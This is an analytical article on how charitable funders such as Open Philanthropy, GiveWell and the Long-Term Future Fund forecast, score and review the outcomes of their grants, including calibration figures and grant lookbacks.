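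The investigators' resolution score was 0.037. With perfect calibration, it would have equaled the variance of their stated probabilities, which was only about 0.05. The score was low mostly because they seldom stated probabilities near 0% or 100%, and to a lesser extent because some of their confident forecasts failed.

Both explanations fit this pattern, because an investigator may say 50% either without having looked into a question or after studying an event that is unpredictable. To find out which explanation is likelier, the funder could ask someone to spend an hour on each of a random sample of questions before they resolve. If that person scored much better than the investigators, lack of time would be the likelier cause; otherwise, the outcomes may just be hard to predict. The outside generalist whom Tetlock recommended in 2016 could have provided such a test.

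### No newer score

The latest public accuracy figures date from March 2022. In 2024, Tereick wrote that the forecasting team would occasionally publish findings, and gave Prieto's review as the example. Coefficient Giving's page about its former Forecasting Fund mentions the internal forecasts but gives no accuracy figures.

Open Philanthropy should have much more data by now. In March 2022, 1,448 forecasts were not yet due, and since so few forecasts were for outcomes four or more years away, over 1,000 of these must have come due since. Together with the forecasts that were already overdue, they could nearly triple the sample, even without counting forecasts written later. If investigators gave probabilities above 90% at the same rate throughout, only about 30 of all 2,850 forecasts would be in that range.

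## What did GiveWell learn from its forecasts and lookbacks?

GiveWell's forecasts tended to be overconfident, as Open Philanthropy's had been, and some came due before staff had done the work needed to check them. When GiveWell later reviewed whole grants, it found much larger errors. It had underestimated the deaths averted by one vaccination grant by nearly half, and overestimated those averted by a vitamin grant about fivefold.

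### The 2024 analysis

GiveWell had long checked individual forecasts, but nobody there had looked at how they performed as a group until 2023. Staff then collected the 660 forecasts they had made about grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. In November 2024 GiveWell published a calibration chart of those 198.

Events that GiveWell considered less than 50% likely happened slightly more often than forecast, and events it considered more than 50% likely happened slightly less often. GiveWell called the first error pessimism and the second optimism, though both are forms of overconfidence.

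In the 10–20% bin, for example, the average forecast was 17% and 25% of the events happened. GiveWell didn't report how many forecasts each bin contained. If they were spread evenly, each bin had about 20. Even with perfect calibration, five or more of 20 events forecast at 17% would happen about a quarter of the time, so the gap in that bin is weak evidence of miscalibration by itself. GiveWell described its overall score as "reasonable" but didn't publish a Brier score, so it is unclear how well its staff separated likely events from unlikely ones.

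GiveWell considered the practical lessons more important than the score. Some forecasts were about its own future analyses, which weren't ready in time. In January 2022 it funded Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme by the charity Evidence Action to install chlorine dispensers where people collect drinking water. GiveWell gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, its best estimate would be that the programme was at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. It didn't have enough new data by then to update the estimate, so it left the forecast open.

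These delays usually happened because a grantee's work took longer than GiveWell had predicted, or because staff hadn't thought carefully about when an update would make sense. More generally, GiveWell found that both its staff and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines.

GiveWell planned to train its researchers in forecasting and to repeat the analysis at the end of 2024 and every year after. It doesn't appear to have published a second analysis in 2025 or 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) credits GiveWell with progress on "forecast reviews" since 2023 but gives no accuracy figures.

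### Public questions on Metaculus

In October 2024 GiveWell began posting some of its questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *Forecast With GiveWell* (2024) announced $3,500 in prizes for comments that explained a forecast well. The prizes didn't depend on the forecasts' accuracy, which would have taken years to establish for some of the questions.

Three GiveWell researchers, including the one closest to the grant, scored each comment without seeing the commenter's name, according to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*. The top comment was about a study of whether giving people in Kenya and India glasses for near vision raises what their households can spend. The commenter, NickLaing, listed several ways the study could be biased, including conflicts of interest and the lack of blinding.

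Another commenter, katifish, considered whether chlorination devices would serve at least 5.8 million people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh by the end of a programme's fourth year. Katifish seemed to assume that the programme would build new water points, but it would fit chlorinators to existing systems. GiveWell took this as a sign that it needed to explain the grant more clearly. On a related question, katifish pointed out that boiling water and seasonal changes might affect chlorine measurements. GiveWell had barely considered either possibility.

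These questions could eventually provide outside forecasts of exactly the same events to compare with GiveWell's, which most grant forecasts lack. The outside forecasts wouldn't be entirely independent, because outsiders can copy the probabilities and reasoning that GiveWell publishes.

### One grant's forecasts

One for the World encourages students to pledge 1% of their future income to charities that GiveWell recommends. In July 2018 GiveWell recommended $153,750 for the organization, as part of a $205,000 grant to hire full-time staff. GiveWell's *One for the World* (2018) lists four forecasts, and later documents report the outcomes.

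| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moves more than $2.5 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2020 | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| If still active, it moves more than $5 million to them in 2023 | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| GiveWell renews its support after one year (by September 2019) | 75% | Renewed in October 2019 | 0.5625 if false, 0.0625 if true |
| GiveWell renews its support after two years (by September 2020) | 50% | Next grant in May 2021 | 0.25 |

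The first forecast clearly did not come true. GiveWell's *One for the World* (2023) reports donations of $317,300 in the 2019–20 academic year and $790,400 in 2020–21. Even combined, they total only $1.1 million. The target was ambitious, since the group had tracked only about $85,000 in donations in 2017. The pandemic also closed campuses in 2020.

The second forecast applied only if One for the World was still active in 2023, which it was. But by that autumn, One for the World had moved only $4.49 million in its entire history, according to its *Impact Report 2022-2023* (2023), and its target for the next year was $1.8 million.

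Whether the third forecast came true depends on how strictly one reads its deadline. EA Funds' *October 2019* (2019) dates the renewal payment to October 25, less than four weeks late. The Brier score for the four forecasts is 0.224 if the third counts as false and 0.099 if it counts as true, so a delay of a few weeks can more than double the score. The fourth forecast is false on a strict reading, because GiveWell's *One for the World* (2022) lists no grant between October 2019 and May 2021. A more lenient reading would not change the score, since the stated probability was 50%. All four forecasts can therefore be resolved.

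When GiveWell renewed the grant in 2019, it recorded three new forecasts but did not score the old ones (GiveWell 2019). It gave an 85% chance that it would make another grant by the end of 2020, but it didn't make one. It also gave a 40% chance that by June 2022 One for the World would move at least twice as much money to top charities as it received from GiveWell, and this seems to have happened.

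In the remaining forecast, GiveWell gave a 67% chance that One for the World would move more money than it received from GiveWell by June 2020. Members donated $312,199 that year, according to One for the World's *Annual Report* (2020), less than the $355,000 renewal grant. But they had donated about $832,000 since the group began, more than the two grants combined. The forecast's wording fits either comparison. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.40 if this one counts as true and 0.51 if it counts as false, so GiveWell would have scored better by forecasting 50% each time.

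These are only seven forecasts about one small grantee, and they predate the period GiveWell analysed in 2024, but they illustrate its point about timelines. In both 2019 and 2020, GiveWell expected to renew its support by a certain date and renewed it after that date. It next gave a 60% chance of renewing by July 2022, and it made the grant that May.

### The first lookbacks

GiveWell's lookbacks review past grants, typically two to three years after it made them. They also estimate the size of a grant's effect, whereas a forecast about donations shows only whether they passed a threshold. Staff examine programme data, talk to the grantee and others, and update their own research, then build a new cost-effectiveness analysis and compare it with the original.

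GiveWell published its first two lookbacks in July 2025, both about grants in Nigeria. One grant funded New Incentives, which gives caregivers small amounts of cash for bringing children to be vaccinated. The other paid for Helen Keller Intl to expand a vitamin A programme for preschool children into five more states. The table uses figures from GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. The cost per death averted is the spending divided by the number of deaths averted.

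| | New Incentives | Helen Keller Intl |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reviewed | $17 million | $5.5 million |
| Deaths averted, original estimate | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Deaths averted, new estimate | 7,900 | 450 |
| Cost per death averted, original estimate | about $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Cost per death averted, new estimate | about $2,200 | about $12,200 |
| Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark, original estimate | 11 | 24 |
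| Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark, new estimate | 25 | 2 to 11, depending on the state |

The benchmark is GiveWell's older estimate of the good done by giving poor people cash. GiveWell now believes cash does three to four times as much good as it had thought, but it kept the old benchmark for now.

GiveWell originally estimated that the vitamin grant would be about twice as cost-effective as the vaccination grant, but its two lookbacks estimated that the vaccination grant was more cost-effective in every state.

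For New Incentives, the main change was the cost of enrolling a child, which GiveWell had expected to be about $40 and now estimates at about $20. At $40 per child, $17 million enrols 425,000 children, and at $20 it enrols 850,000. GiveWell's original and new estimates of deaths averted therefore both work out to roughly one for every hundred children enrolled. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's efforts to cut costs and the falling value of the Nigerian currency, but it had not studied how much each contributed.

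The lookback tested GiveWell's assumption about costs much better than its assumption about how many deaths the programme averts per child. The second assumption relies on an earlier randomized trial, and GiveWell had no new one. GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2024) uses that trial to estimate that the programme raises the share of vaccinated children by 11 to 22 percentage points. If the trial overstated the effect, the original forecast and the lookback both overestimate deaths averted, but the programme would still look about twice as good as expected.

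The vitamin grant fell short of expectations for a different reason. New data suggested that fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more of them would have received supplements without the campaigns. GiveWell remains very uncertain about the deficiency rates, and therefore about the figure of 450 deaths. It also had doubts about the surveys that showed high coverage. Helen Keller Intl left two of the new states soon after starting because GiveWell's estimates for them had fallen below its funding threshold. GiveWell thinks these exits may have strained relations with the state governments and contributed to later declines in coverage.

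### The correction

GiveWell published these results on July 9, 2025, and found an error in the New Incentives calculation on July 21. The version online at that time, GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), reflected its analysis as of December 2024. New Incentives staff had reviewed the page before publication.

The mistake was in the estimated cost per death averted. GiveWell had reported that its full $120 million in funding for New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths, and it raised this estimate to about 45,000. It also decided that highlighting the full $120 million had been misleading, because New Incentives hadn't yet spent all the money or enrolled all the children. The corrected page instead compares expectations and results for the first $17 million, and the figures of 4,300 and 7,900 come from that comparison. GiveWell corrected similar problems in the Helen Keller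 lookback, with little effect on its overall assessment.

The correction did not change GiveWell's main conclusion about New Incentives, that the grant averted far more deaths than expected. But it increased one of the headline estimates by two thirds, nearly as much as the difference between expectation and result that the lookback was meant to measure. A funder can learn much more from a lookback than from a resolved forecast, but also has more opportunities to make a mistake.

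### Later lookbacks

GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the transcript of a June 2026 webinar, adds three more cases. The most disappointing was Dispensers for Safe Water, to which GiveWell granted about $65 million in 2022. Evidence Action installed about as many dispensers as planned, but GiveWell had expected about half of the people to use them, and the actual share was closer to one in six.

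The charity's routine monitoring hadn't revealed this. The first warning came from a separate study in Kenya, also funded by GiveWell, which found much less chlorine use. The comparison was imperfect, because the villages only partly overlapped and the researchers had collected some of the data during the pandemic. GiveWell and Evidence Action therefore commissioned independent surveys, which confirmed the problem. GiveWell believes that the charity's data collectors had departed from the written procedure, particularly in choosing households and interpreting chlorine tests. Modest errors can compound, so four that each inflate a figure by a third would roughly triple it.

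GiveWell decided not to renew funding for the programme whose cost-effectiveness it had been unable to update by April 2023, according to *Looking Back to Give Better*, its written recap of the webinar. The programme had so few users that the 60% forecast would probably have turned out false. Because the forecast was still unresolved in 2024, it did not count against GiveWell in that year's calibration chart. If delayed forecasts often concern troubled programmes, the 198 resolved ones would make GiveWell look more accurate than it was.

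The lookback on a 2023 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was the most direct test of a program's effect. GiveWell had expected net campaigns to reduce child mortality by about 25%. Because provinces held their campaigns at different times, its researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after one. They found a reduction of about 25%, so the grant was about as cost-effective as expected. The survey data had existed for years, but GiveWell had lacked the staff time to analyse them. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, helped make the analysis feasible.

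GiveWell also sent surveyors to ask people about the net campaigns, mainly in places where there had been difficulties. The surveyors heard about fraud, distributors who favoured people they knew, and nets used to build log rafts. GiveWell had allowed for such losses in its original estimate and thought the problems were about as serious as it had assumed.

Alex Cohen, a programme director at GiveWell, drew the lesson that an estimate slightly below GiveWell's threshold may not be a clear reason to refuse a grant, for example when a programme is estimated to be eight times as good as the benchmark and GiveWell requires ten. The estimate for New Incentives was wrong by a factor of about two, and Cohen recalled that it had hovered around the threshold when GiveWell was first considering the grant.

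### Why these grants can be checked

GiveWell can make such comparisons because it can break the effect of a vaccination or vitamin programme into steps and measure most of them. Accounts and enrolment records show the cost per child, surveys show how many children received the vaccine or supplement, and randomized trials estimate the effect. Staff can replace each original assumption with newer data and see how much the overall estimate changes.

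Even so, the data are sometimes poor. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell acknowledges "important gaps" in how it follows up on monitoring and cost data that raise concerns. Helen Keller Intl now requires independent checks of 10% of the households in its surveys.

The comparison is much harder when a grantee advises a government. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell directed $13 million to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply health facilities with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The share of facilities with the drug in stock rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government already wanted to increase the supply and might have done so without help.

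GiveWell looked at the supply of medicines that the grant didn't target, including paracetamol and oral rehydration salts. Their availability also rose, but more slowly, which suggests that the advice helped. Tanzanian officials also told GiveWell that the grantee, Results for Development, had rebuilt their model of amoxicillin demand, whose estimates had been too low. GiveWell concluded that the grant was about as cost-effective as it had predicted, though with less confidence than in the other cases. The officials also said that Results for Development had helped them predict how many bed nets and HIV drugs they would need, a benefit GiveWell had not expected when it made the grant.

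## What has been published about forecasts on AI safety grants?

No funder seems to have published an accuracy score for its forecasts about AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy could probably calculate one, since its database produces a calibration dashboard for each team, but Prieto published only combined figures and the fact that three quarters of focus areas scored better than 0.25. Prieto left out three areas in which the funder had given less than $10 million. AI wasn't one of them, so it was probably counted, but its score could have been better or worse than 0.25. None of the seven sample forecasts mentions AI.

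A separate score for AI grants might not have been very informative in 2022. Accuracy varies so much between forecasts that the average score of 100 independent forecasts would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.035, slightly more than the funder's entire lead over someone who always forecasts 50%.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

One forecast about an AI safety grant is public. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that, two years later, both the Center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider its reputation in the field "reasonably good".

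Both conditions had to hold, so each must have had at least a 50% chance. If they were independent and equally likely, each had a chance of about 71%. If the funder was almost sure of the good reputation, it must have given the spending target little more than a 50% chance. The two were probably related, because a respected centre finds it easier to raise money. A reader can't recover the separate estimates from the single number, and a "False" in the database wouldn't show which condition had failed.

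Whether the Center would meet the spending condition depended largely on other funders. Spread evenly, the grant came to about $1.1 million a year, roughly $0.9 million short of the $2 million threshold. Russell had money from three other sources, but Open Philanthropy understood that most of it was already committed or soon would be, and it knew of no other funder likely to give the Center substantial support in the near future. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which would have brought the total to between $1.8 million and $2.1 million a year, but Open Philanthropy considered those grants very competitive. The Center could also have reached $2 million by spending its grant faster than planned, or Open Philanthropy could have given it more.

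Russell thought that a fully funded Center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The threshold, though demanding given the money the Center had, was therefore modest compared with what it could use.

The reputation condition is harder to resolve. The forecast doesn't specify who the advisers are or how many there are, and "one or more" becomes easier to satisfy as the funder asks more people. If ten advisers each had an independent 20% chance of approving, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one approved. It is also unclear whether "the field" means AI safety, which was tiny in 2016, or AI research as a whole.

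Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the outcome. It renewed the grant in 2021, and its short page about the renewal gives a new total of $11,955,246 over five years but includes neither the old forecast nor a new one. The renewal is some evidence that the funder still thought well of the Center, but little evidence about the Center's spending in 2018. The new grant came to about $2.4 million a year, which is enough to pass the old threshold by itself, but it came three years too late to count toward the forecast.

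Even a published answer would not show whether Open Philanthropy can beat a coin toss on AI grants, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the predicted event happens. The answer could help show whether the funder's 50% forecasts come true about half the time, but only when combined with the results of dozens of other 50% forecasts.

Timing partly explains the lack of similar forecasts. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and its detailed public write-ups largely ended a month after it recommended the Berkeley grant. Some later AI pages are very short. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel* consists of two sentences about a $1,071,000 grant to have experts forecast harmful AI capabilities, and it contains no forecast about the grant itself.

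### Why the Long-Term Future Fund didn't forecast

In the Long-Term Future Fund's public question session on December 4–7, 2020, a participant called MichaelA pointed to Open Philanthropy's forecasts and asked whether the fund's managers made any of their own. Oliver Habryka, one of the five volunteer managers, replied that they hadn't done so in the past.

Habryka had tried to use forecasts in running LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI. Writing a set of forecasts that felt useful for judging the site's performance took at least five to ten hours. Getting five "relatively disagreeable people" to agree on exactly what to measure also took a long time, so Habryka didn't think the process was feasible for many grants.

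MichaelA replied that the managers didn't need to agree. Each could forecast whichever versions of a question seemed sensible, and the fund could later ignore any versions that proved badly worded. Agreement does seem unnecessary, since Open Philanthropy lets a single investigator write the forecasts. Ignoring questions later is riskier, because the fund is more likely to notice bad wording when the answer is embarrassing.

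The two funders were also timing different tasks. Open Philanthropy's investigators typically spend seconds or minutes on a forecast, while Habryka was counting the time needed to find questions whose answers would show whether a project was going well. A manager could estimate in a minute whether a researcher will post two papers within a year, but would need much longer to decide whether two papers would be a good sign.

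The managers scored each application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact, instead of forecasting. Gleave, another manager, thought these scores provided much of the value of a detailed forecast. One planned use was to find out whether the fund should require broad agreement or support anything that at least one manager was excited about. The managers could do this by checking how grants with widely differing scores had turned out.

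A score of +3 can't turn out to be right or wrong, however, because it has no date and refers to no particular event. It can only be compared with a later judgment of the same grant. Gleave also said that the scores weren't directly comparable across time. Since the fund normally supported only applications that averaged about 2.5 or more, almost all the grants it could check would have scores in the top half of the positive range, and it would rarely learn how the rejected projects would have done. Gleave didn't know of any rejected project that had turned out to be really good, but hadn't looked systematically and would have heard only about those that found money elsewhere.

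The fund followed up on its grants in other ways. Grantees had to submit progress reports, and managers examined past work in detail if someone applied for a renewal. They also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or seemed to have gone especially well or badly. Managers can learn a lot about particular grants this way, but they can't tell how often they were right, because they chose to review some grants on the basis of their results.

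### A lighter version

A participant called Linch, who later became a manager of the fund, suggested a forecast that would take almost no time to write. A manager would state the probability of still being "very excited" about a grant after 12, 24 or 120 months, and the probability of being "extremely excited". The same two questions would work for every grant.

The second question could test the fund's attitude to risk. Suppose managers typically gave a 10% chance of extreme excitement. If 1% of grants led to it, the managers were overrating long shots, and if 30% did, they were probably too cautious about them. The test would be slow, though, because the fund made only 34 grants in 2020, and well-calibrated managers would expect three or four such successes from that many.

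Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, thought the proposal would help managers think but worried that they would talk themselves into staying excited. Vollmer preferred forecasting an outsider's opinion, for example whether a named person would rate their excitement about the grant at 7 out of 10 or higher after a year. The managers would choose someone they trusted who was likely to hear about the project anyway, so resolving the forecast would take little effort. Open Philanthropy's sample forecast about a trusted expert's opinion has nearly the same design.

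Vollmer planned to encourage the EA Funds teams to try something like this and was personally keen on quick forecasts for perhaps half of all grants. Gleave was open to forecasts for some larger grants. The next year a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021), made one public attempt in a grant report. It forecast what experts would think of Giving Green, which recommends climate charities. A reader welcomed the attempt but found the question hard to answer, because the fund hadn't specified how many experts it would ask, and the right probability would be different for 3 than for 20. The forecast about the Berkeley centre had the same flaw.

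The Long-Term Future Fund itself doesn't seem to have routinely forecast its grants' outcomes. Its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes the same scoring from −5 to +5, with the funding threshold raised to 2.9. The outgoing chair's long account of the fund, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), doesn't mention outcome forecasts either. Managers may still have made some privately.

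By then the fund had much less time for each grant. It made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, almost eight times as many as in 2020, and most managers worked three to ten hours a week. At Habryka's rate, writing forecasts for all 263 would have taken at least 1,300 hours, roughly what five managers working five hours a week would do in a year. Linch's two questions would have taken perhaps ten hours in total.

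The growth also weakened the test that Gleave had proposed. According to Bergal, by default only one manager now looked at most applications, with Bergal often checking the decision. That left no disagreement to study on grants that only one person scored. The fund had also stopped writing detailed reports on its grants, and 11% of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that it didn't report publicly.

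### An outside review of 23 grants

The closest thing to a scored record of the fund's grants is an outsider's review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). It covers grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so each grantee had had about two years to produce something. Sempere skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
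|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| All | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere decided what was "expected" of each grant by reading the fund's published rationale, not by looking up a recorded probability. He then judged whether the grantee had achieved its purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. The applications were not public. A grantee could therefore beat expectations by doing excellent work or because the manager had written a modest rationale.

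One of the two assessments that Sempere published in full concerns Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His videos were getting about 20,000 views each when the fund made the grant, and the nine from the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depended on whether the videos led people to do research or give money, which was still uncertain. A fund manager could easily have made a forecast of the average views. The result would have been a surprise if the manager had given a 10% chance to an average above 100,000, but roughly what the fund expected if the manager had given it 60%.

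The other assessment covers a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Sempere relied mostly on the organizer's own account and judged that the grant had been as successful as expected. The review therefore covers more than AI safety, and Sempere didn't report separate results for the AI grants.

Sempere could judge 17 of the 23 grants, and 11 of those (65%) did at least as well as expected. Depending on how the six he couldn't judge turned out, the true share for all 23 could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Those six were larger than average and received 36% of the money. Sempere had searched only briefly, using Google and two discussion forums. When he followed up on some grantees with little online presence, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of visible results didn't prove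 that a grant had failed.

Sempere described the results as a success rate of 30 to 40%, apparently counting only the grants that beat expectations. He found this disappointing at first but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One reader's first reaction was that the results were too good and the fund should have taken more risk. Nobody could settle the question from these figures, because the managers hadn't recorded how many failures they expected.

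Six grants exceeded expectations and six fell short, which another reader took as a sign of good calibration. These counts can't show calibration in the sense used for grant forecasts, because there are no stated probabilities to compare with the outcomes. They suggest at most that the fund's rationales, as Sempere read them, weren't wildly optimistic.

In the review, grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to perform significantly better, which is its most useful pattern for a forecaster. Sempere shared a longer version with some of the fund's managers, who found it at least somewhat useful, but he kept the individual verdicts private to avoid hurting grantees with judgments that might be wrong.

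### A failed grant without a forecast

A later forum post, *Review of past grants*, singled out a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game. The game was meant to explain the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years after the grant, the post reported finding no trace of the game.

The grant's main evaluator agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. That may well have been the evaluator's view in 2022, but without a forecast recorded then, donors have only this later explanation. A recorded 20% chance of a finished game would have shown that the fund knowingly accepted a probable failure, while 80% would have shown that it misjudged the developer.

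Another member of the fund's staff said that for a similar grant they would now try to tie payments to concrete criteria, although agreeing on them could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. Criteria clear enough to trigger a payment are also clear enough to forecast, so where the fund had already agreed on them, adding a probability would have taken almost no extra work.

### Other funders

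Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, makes some forecasts. Townsend (2023) examined Longview's work in *Evaluation report*, written for Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors. Forecasts were an optional part of Longview's grant investigations, and Longview told Townsend that it now checked them only when it renewed a grant.

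This rule probably makes the checked forecasts look better than the rest. Grantees who do badly are less likely to get a renewal, so Longview would seldom check the forecasts about them. Open Philanthropy's procedure also covers grants that it doesn't renew.

Townsend checked one set of Longview's forecasts, which predicted how a grantee would do on several key measures. Longview's two follow-up documents hadn't fully assessed whether the forecasts were right. Using public information, Townsend found that the grantee had performed at or above the level they implied. The report doesn't give the probabilities or name the grantee, which may have nothing to do with AI. One good result is little evidence of accuracy, and a funder whose grantees always exceeded its forecasts would be too pessimistic. Townsend discloses that Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, because it had helped create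 the Longview fund and had written the fund's public reports.

Townsend also compared Longview's fund with the Long-Term Future Fund and couldn't tell which would do more good with an extra dollar. Longview seemed to have the better process, although Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) also found a "good basic process" at the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split its own fund for catastrophic risks equally between them. Townsend explained that experts in this area often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm and that feedback on results is hard to find, so the evaluation depended heavily on how the funders made decisions.

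Other funders use numbers that rank applications without predicting anything that could later be checked. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund scores applications from −5 to +5, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3, according to its *Our grantmaking process*. Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes a system borrowed from chess that rates opportunities by comparing them in pairs. Founders Pledge wanted to avoid "spurious rigor", where a method looks rigorous but its numbers "come from thin air". The same worry applies to a probability that an investigator writes down in a few seconds, but funders can eventually identify a bad set of probabilities by comparing it with outcomes.

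### Forecasts about AI itself

Open Philanthropy has been more open about forecasts of AI progress. In 2019 it commissioned 111 questions on the subject from Metaculus, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. The forecasters were outsiders predicting the technology, so their results can't show how well the funder's staff predict what a grantee will do.

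The AI staff were familiar with scoring. According to Tereick (2024), Prieto had come from Muehlhauser's AI governance team, which had been responsible for the funder's forecasting grants before they became a separate programme.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen revisit the funder's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance that AI would bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2036. They write that the estimate felt very bold at the time, and that some of their early views now seem accurate or even conservative. They also explain what the AI programme funds and how its strategy has changed, but they don't report whether its grantees did what investigators had predicted.

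## Can funders be trusted to write and grade their own forecasts?

A funder's own record can probably reveal gross overconfidence, but it can't establish small differences in accuracy. Open Philanthropy's mean Brier score was only 0.033 better than that of a constant 50% forecast, and lenient resolution or missing outcomes could plausibly account for much of that gap. Nothing suggests that investigators cheated, but Prieto points out that the biases could be subconscious. In the workshop slides, Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people try to do well on it, because investigators both choose and resolve their own forecasts.

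### Choosing the questions

An investigator who picks easy questions gets a better score without knowing any more about the grantee. Suppose one in ten of the investigator's forecasts is a 97% chance that the grantee will still exist in a year. If calibrated, these easy forecasts would score about 0.03 on average. If the other forecasts averaged 0.217, adding the easy ones would improve the overall score to 0.198.

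Open Philanthropy's investigators don't seem to have added many near-certain predictions to improve their scores. Of the 743 forecasts marked true or false, only eight were above 90% and 44 were at or below 10%. Doing so would have put many more forecasts in those two ranges. The investigators' choice of questions may even have hurt their scores, if they tended to ask about whatever they were least sure of.

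It is harder to check whether the forecasts cover important outcomes. One reader of Prieto's analysis worried that investigators would prefer to forecast minor details, where a mistake matters less. The funder would then learn little from their accuracy about how well they predict the results a grant depends on. Prieto worried instead that investigators may give vital questions no extra thought, because a miss counts the same on a trivial question as on a vital one.

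The average score can't be used to detect either problem. Suppose an investigator gives nine hiring and publication milestones a 70% chance each, and all nine happen. Each forecast scores 0.09. If the investigator also gives the grant's main result an 80% chance and it fails, that forecast scores 0.64. The average is 0.145, far better than the funder's overall score.

### Resolving one's own forecasts

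Investigators usually resolve their own forecasts, so they decide the unclear cases, such as whether a charity played "a lead role" in a campaign. An investigator who resolves these cases the way they predicted gets a better score. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if marked true and 0.49 if marked false, where lower is better.

Even a small share of such cases would matter. Suppose investigators had graded 37 of the 743 forecasts (5%) in their own favour, and had stated a probability of either 70% or 30% in each. Correcting those grades would raise the mean score from 0.217 to 0.237. Correcting about 61 such grades (8%) would eliminate the lead over 0.25.

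An investigator who likes a grantee may mark doubtful milestones as achieved, whatever the forecast was. This improves the score on 70% forecasts but worsens it on 30% forecasts, so it could make the investigator look too pessimistic about milestones they had forecast as unlikely.

Investigators can also avoid a miss by deciding that an embarrassing question was too vague and marking it "Not Assessed". They used that option 115 times. Prieto had no systematic data on how many of these forecasts were vague and how many were void, for example because the grant never went ahead. If 30 of them were 70% forecasts that failed, counting them would raise the mean score to 0.228.

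### Forecasts that help sell a grant

The investigator's write-up is also an argument for the grant, so a high probability of success may help persuade the people who approve it. Exaggerating that probability worsens the investigator's expected Brier score, but the forecast may be scored two years later, while the funder decides on the grant soon after reading the write-up.

How tempting this is depends on how much the forecasts influence decisions. Prieto wasn't sure how much they did, but thought decision-makers treated them as just one piece of evidence.

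The average forecast was about 50%, and 51% of the events happened. This is evidence against widespread inflation only if investigators resolved their forecasts fairly. Inflation and lenient resolving can hide each other. For example, an investigator might believe that each of 20 milestones has a 60% chance but write 75%. If 12 clearly happen and the investigator generously counts three near misses as well, the calibration chart shows 15 out of 20, exactly matching the 75% forecast. The funder would discover the problem only if someone else resolved the same forecasts.

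### The missing forecasts

By March 2022, 1,345 forecasts had come due, and 602 of them had no true-or-false answer. Of these, 487 were overdue and 115 were "Not Assessed". If the 602 would have had a mean Brier score of 0.30, the overall score would be:

(743 × 0.217 + 602 × 0.30) / 1,345 = 0.254

That is slightly worse than always saying 50%. Other assumptions give other results.

| Assumed mean score of the 602 | Mean score of all 1,345 |
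|---|---|
| 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 0.25 | 0.232 |
| 0.291 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | 0.254 |

Assuming an average score of 0.30 for the missing forecasts is pessimistic. The investigators' stated probabilities averaged about 50%, with a variance of about 0.05. Forecasts with that average and spread would score about 0.30 if they were unrelated to what happened. The assumption therefore requires that investigators who had some skill on the resolved forecasts had none on the missing ones. Some of the 115 were void and don't belong in any average. Adding only the 487 overdue forecasts, at 0.30 each, gives an overall score of 0.250. Investigators therefore probably did better than 0.25 on the full set, but their true lead could easily have been half the published one.

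The overdue forecasts would not necessarily have scored worse. Most were unresolved because the grant was still active and might be renewed, which suggests that few of these grantees had failed outright. But an investigator may put off resolving forecasts about a grant that is going badly.

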